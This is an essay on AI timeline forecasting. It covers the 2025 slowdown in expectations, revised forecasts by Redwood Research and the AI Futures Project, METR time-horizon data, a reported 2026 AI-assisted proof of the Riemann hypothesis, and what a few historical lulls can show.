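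Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress by "grind", which forecasters can extrapolate, and progress by insight, which they mostly can't. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. They saw its age as some evidence that a proof was not close. Laplace's rule supports this view, since after 153 years of failure it gives an 8% chance of a proof in the next 14 years.

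### Why many people saw a slowdown in 2025

At the start of 2025, many people in the industry expected very fast progress. OpenAI had just introduced its first reasoning models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. News reports in late 2024 had suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller improvements than developers had hoped, but reasoning models seemed to offer another way forward.

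By the end of the year the mood had reversed. Over about 12 months, the expected date of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus slipped by 28 months, from July 2031 to November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that covers AI.

80,000 Hours traces the change to several discoveries. Developers had trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks. The models became much better at mathematics but couldn't reliably book a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement also seemed to come from thinking longer. Developers had been able to raise thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough chips to multiply it by ten or a hundred again.

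More reinforcement learning looked expensive too. A model may write hundreds of pages while attempting a problem and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, estimated that this teaches a model perhaps a millionth as much per unit of compute as pretraining. 80,000 Hours later added that the data behind this estimate were limited and came from early models. It also cited Epoch AI's reply that the cost of running models at a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so an expensive method can soon become affordable.

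Some journalists and academics treated OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 as proof that AI had stopped improving. GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling up pretraining, because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Still, Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw OpenAI's decision not to train a much larger model as some evidence that the company expected weak returns from more pretraining.

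### Two forecasts that moved later

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could do all of AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than in 2024 (185 days) or over the longer record (210 days). But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was quite possible, such as an eight-hour horizon by the middle of 2025, and GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. This counted as evidence against the fastest scenarios, in which progress would have been well above that of an ordinary good year.

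The passage of time explains little of the fall from 25% to 15%. If the chance had been spread evenly over the four years to 2029, eight months passing without the event would have lowered it only to about 22%. Greenblatt presumably thought the event least likely in the early months, which would make the drop even smaller.

Most of Greenblatt's reasoning concerned the steps that remained. He expected the length of tasks AI could complete to double every 170 days, which would put AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time about four years away. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would take doublings every 96 days, and he gave it a 25% chance. After that, he expected around two years to pass before AI could do all research engineering, and another three months to a year and a half before it could do the rest of AI research. Without a large breakthrough, there was hardly enough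 time for these steps before 2029.

Greenblatt's forecast for 2033 changed less because the evidence against the fastest scenarios also showed a year of progress on or above the trend. That made him more confident that fast progress would last, which partly offset the loss of the fastest scenarios. One reader asked whether he was changing his mind too much over a single model, since OpenAI might have aimed to make it cheap to run rather than impressive.

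The AI Futures Project published its revised model in December 2025. Its members had become well known in April for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. With typical settings, their old model had predicted a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better and much faster than a company's best programmers, in January 2027. The new model predicted it in December 2031. They broke down the five-year difference as follows.

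| Change | Delay in years |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 |
| Revised estimates, mainly of time horizons | 1 |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 |
| Compute for experiments, which the old model had left out | 1 |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from observing that AI had improved more slowly than expected. That figure used the 80% time horizon, so it left out a strong result by Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% time horizon. Most of the rest came from correcting the model. Its makers had assumed, without noticing, that software improvements would not become harder to find as research advanced. The old version also contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI was already helping.

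About seven-eighths of the several-year delay in the *AI 2027* forecast had nothing to do with what happened in 2025, so headlines about the delay could easily have misled readers into thinking that the year had gone badly for AI. The forecasters' own views changed less than their model did. Eli Lifland, for example, had already distrusted the old model and expected a superhuman coder in 2030, two years later than it predicted.

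### What the measurements showed

Over the same period, Epoch AI's capability index rose faster than before. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. 80,000 Hours placed GPT-5 in the middle of the faster trend.

People who registered forecasts at the start of 2025 also did well on average. 80,000 Hours describes a study of forecasters who mostly expected human-level AI soon. They overestimated some benchmark results and underestimated others, with little error overall. Their large mistake was underestimating the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, which reached $30 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected.

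It was more reasonable to worry that fast progress would not last than to claim that it had stopped. Greenblatt noted that the time-horizon data could also reflect a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth at the old rate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought in December that a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, because companies could not keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly.

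The next results were better than Greenblatt had expected. At one doubling every 170 days, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to a little under 5 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end of METR's range, 5 hours, is slightly above the expected figure. The eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had thought possible by mid-2025 seems to have arrived about six months late.

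### The reversal of 2026

Opinion had started to turn before Opus 4.6 appeared, as programmers discovered over the winter holidays how much Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could do without help. In February, 80,000 Hours added a note to its month-old article saying that many experts were shortening their forecasts again. It suspected that opinion had swung too far in both directions. Its best guess was that many small improvements had made the models good enough for everyday work, which would have felt like a sudden acceleration even if the pace of progress was steady.

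A less ambiguous result then came in mathematics. In August, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Anthropic reported that the attempt produced other new results. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent experts confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) counts the hypothesis among hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

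Forecasters had not expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict when such an insight would come. But the proof also weakens their distinction between insight and gradual progress, because much of the insight came from a general-purpose model built through years of larger training runs and gradual improvements. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the work towards a promising approach,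 and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

It is less clear how much the proof reveals about human-level AI. Computers can check answers in mathematics, so reasoning models should improve fastest there. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Some of the first AI researchers wrongly believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. The comparison with chess is limited, because chess programs could only play chess, whereas models like Claude also write software and answer questions about law or medicine.

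In November, several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, by Buntz, reports that on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, Patel said AI was a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. Patel's essay of that day, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if companies don't slow down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

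The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecast, less than a year after lengthening it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz connects these changes to METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. He agrees with shortening forecasts but thinks people should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much of this. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when it is only a serious possibility.

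### Forecasters who still expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2022 study of image classifiers, remains more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for the full automation of work and about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Even this may be earlier than his previous view, since he appeared in 2025 on an episode of Patel's podcast titled "AGI is still 30 years away". 80,000 Hours notes that well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have also shortened their forecasts from several decades to about ten years.

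The main sceptical argument is that better scores don't solve certain basic research problems. People keep learning on the job, need only a few examples to learn something new, and cope with situations unlike any they have seen. Sceptics argue that today's models do these things poorly, that making them larger won't fix this, and that nobody can say how long the necessary research will take. A sceptic could accept every measurement of fast progress since 2024 and still expect a long wait, because none of them directly measures these abilities.

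Kokotajlo replies that people have announced one limit of deep learning after another for ten years, and that developers have overcome nearly all of them. He takes two limits seriously, in continual learning and in learning from few examples, and admits that he doesn't know how far models are from human level in either. But he thinks AI might automate AI research without these abilities, for example by learning from the combined experience of all its copies, and then help to develop them. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI research doesn't depend on the missing abilities.

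### What four cases can establish

Four quiet periods are too few to estimate how long such periods last. If a lull "ends soon" when a major advance follows within about two years of people noticing it, the lulls of the 2000s and 2025 would count, but the two funding collapses would not. Starting from Laplace's assumption that all probabilities are equally likely, two cases out of four give a 90% range of 19% to 81% for the probability that the next lull ends soon. The true uncertainty is larger, because the four cases come from one field and differ in almost every other way.

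People disagree even about how many quiet periods there have been. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", although other historians start the first AI winter in about 1973. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing explosively. A lull dated from 1973 could be said to have ended within a decade if expert systems count as a major advance, or could be extended to 2012 if only steps towards general AI count.

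People name long lulls but soon forget a bad year that ends in a breakthrough, so a list of AI winters makes quiet periods look longer than they usually are. A fair sample would include every time someone announced that AI had stalled, but nobody has compiled one. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes similar problems with old forecasts of all kinds. Many are too vague to check, few state how confident the forecaster was, and there is rarely a simple baseline to compare them with.

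These few cases are enough to show that a lull can be long, as in the 1970s, and that an advance can come without years of warning, as in 2012 and 2026. The slowdown of 2025 shows that forecasts can move later while measured progress speeds up, either because people had expected even more progress or because they had found mistakes in their models. We can't make the same comparison for 1973, because nobody had an index of general capability to check the mood against.
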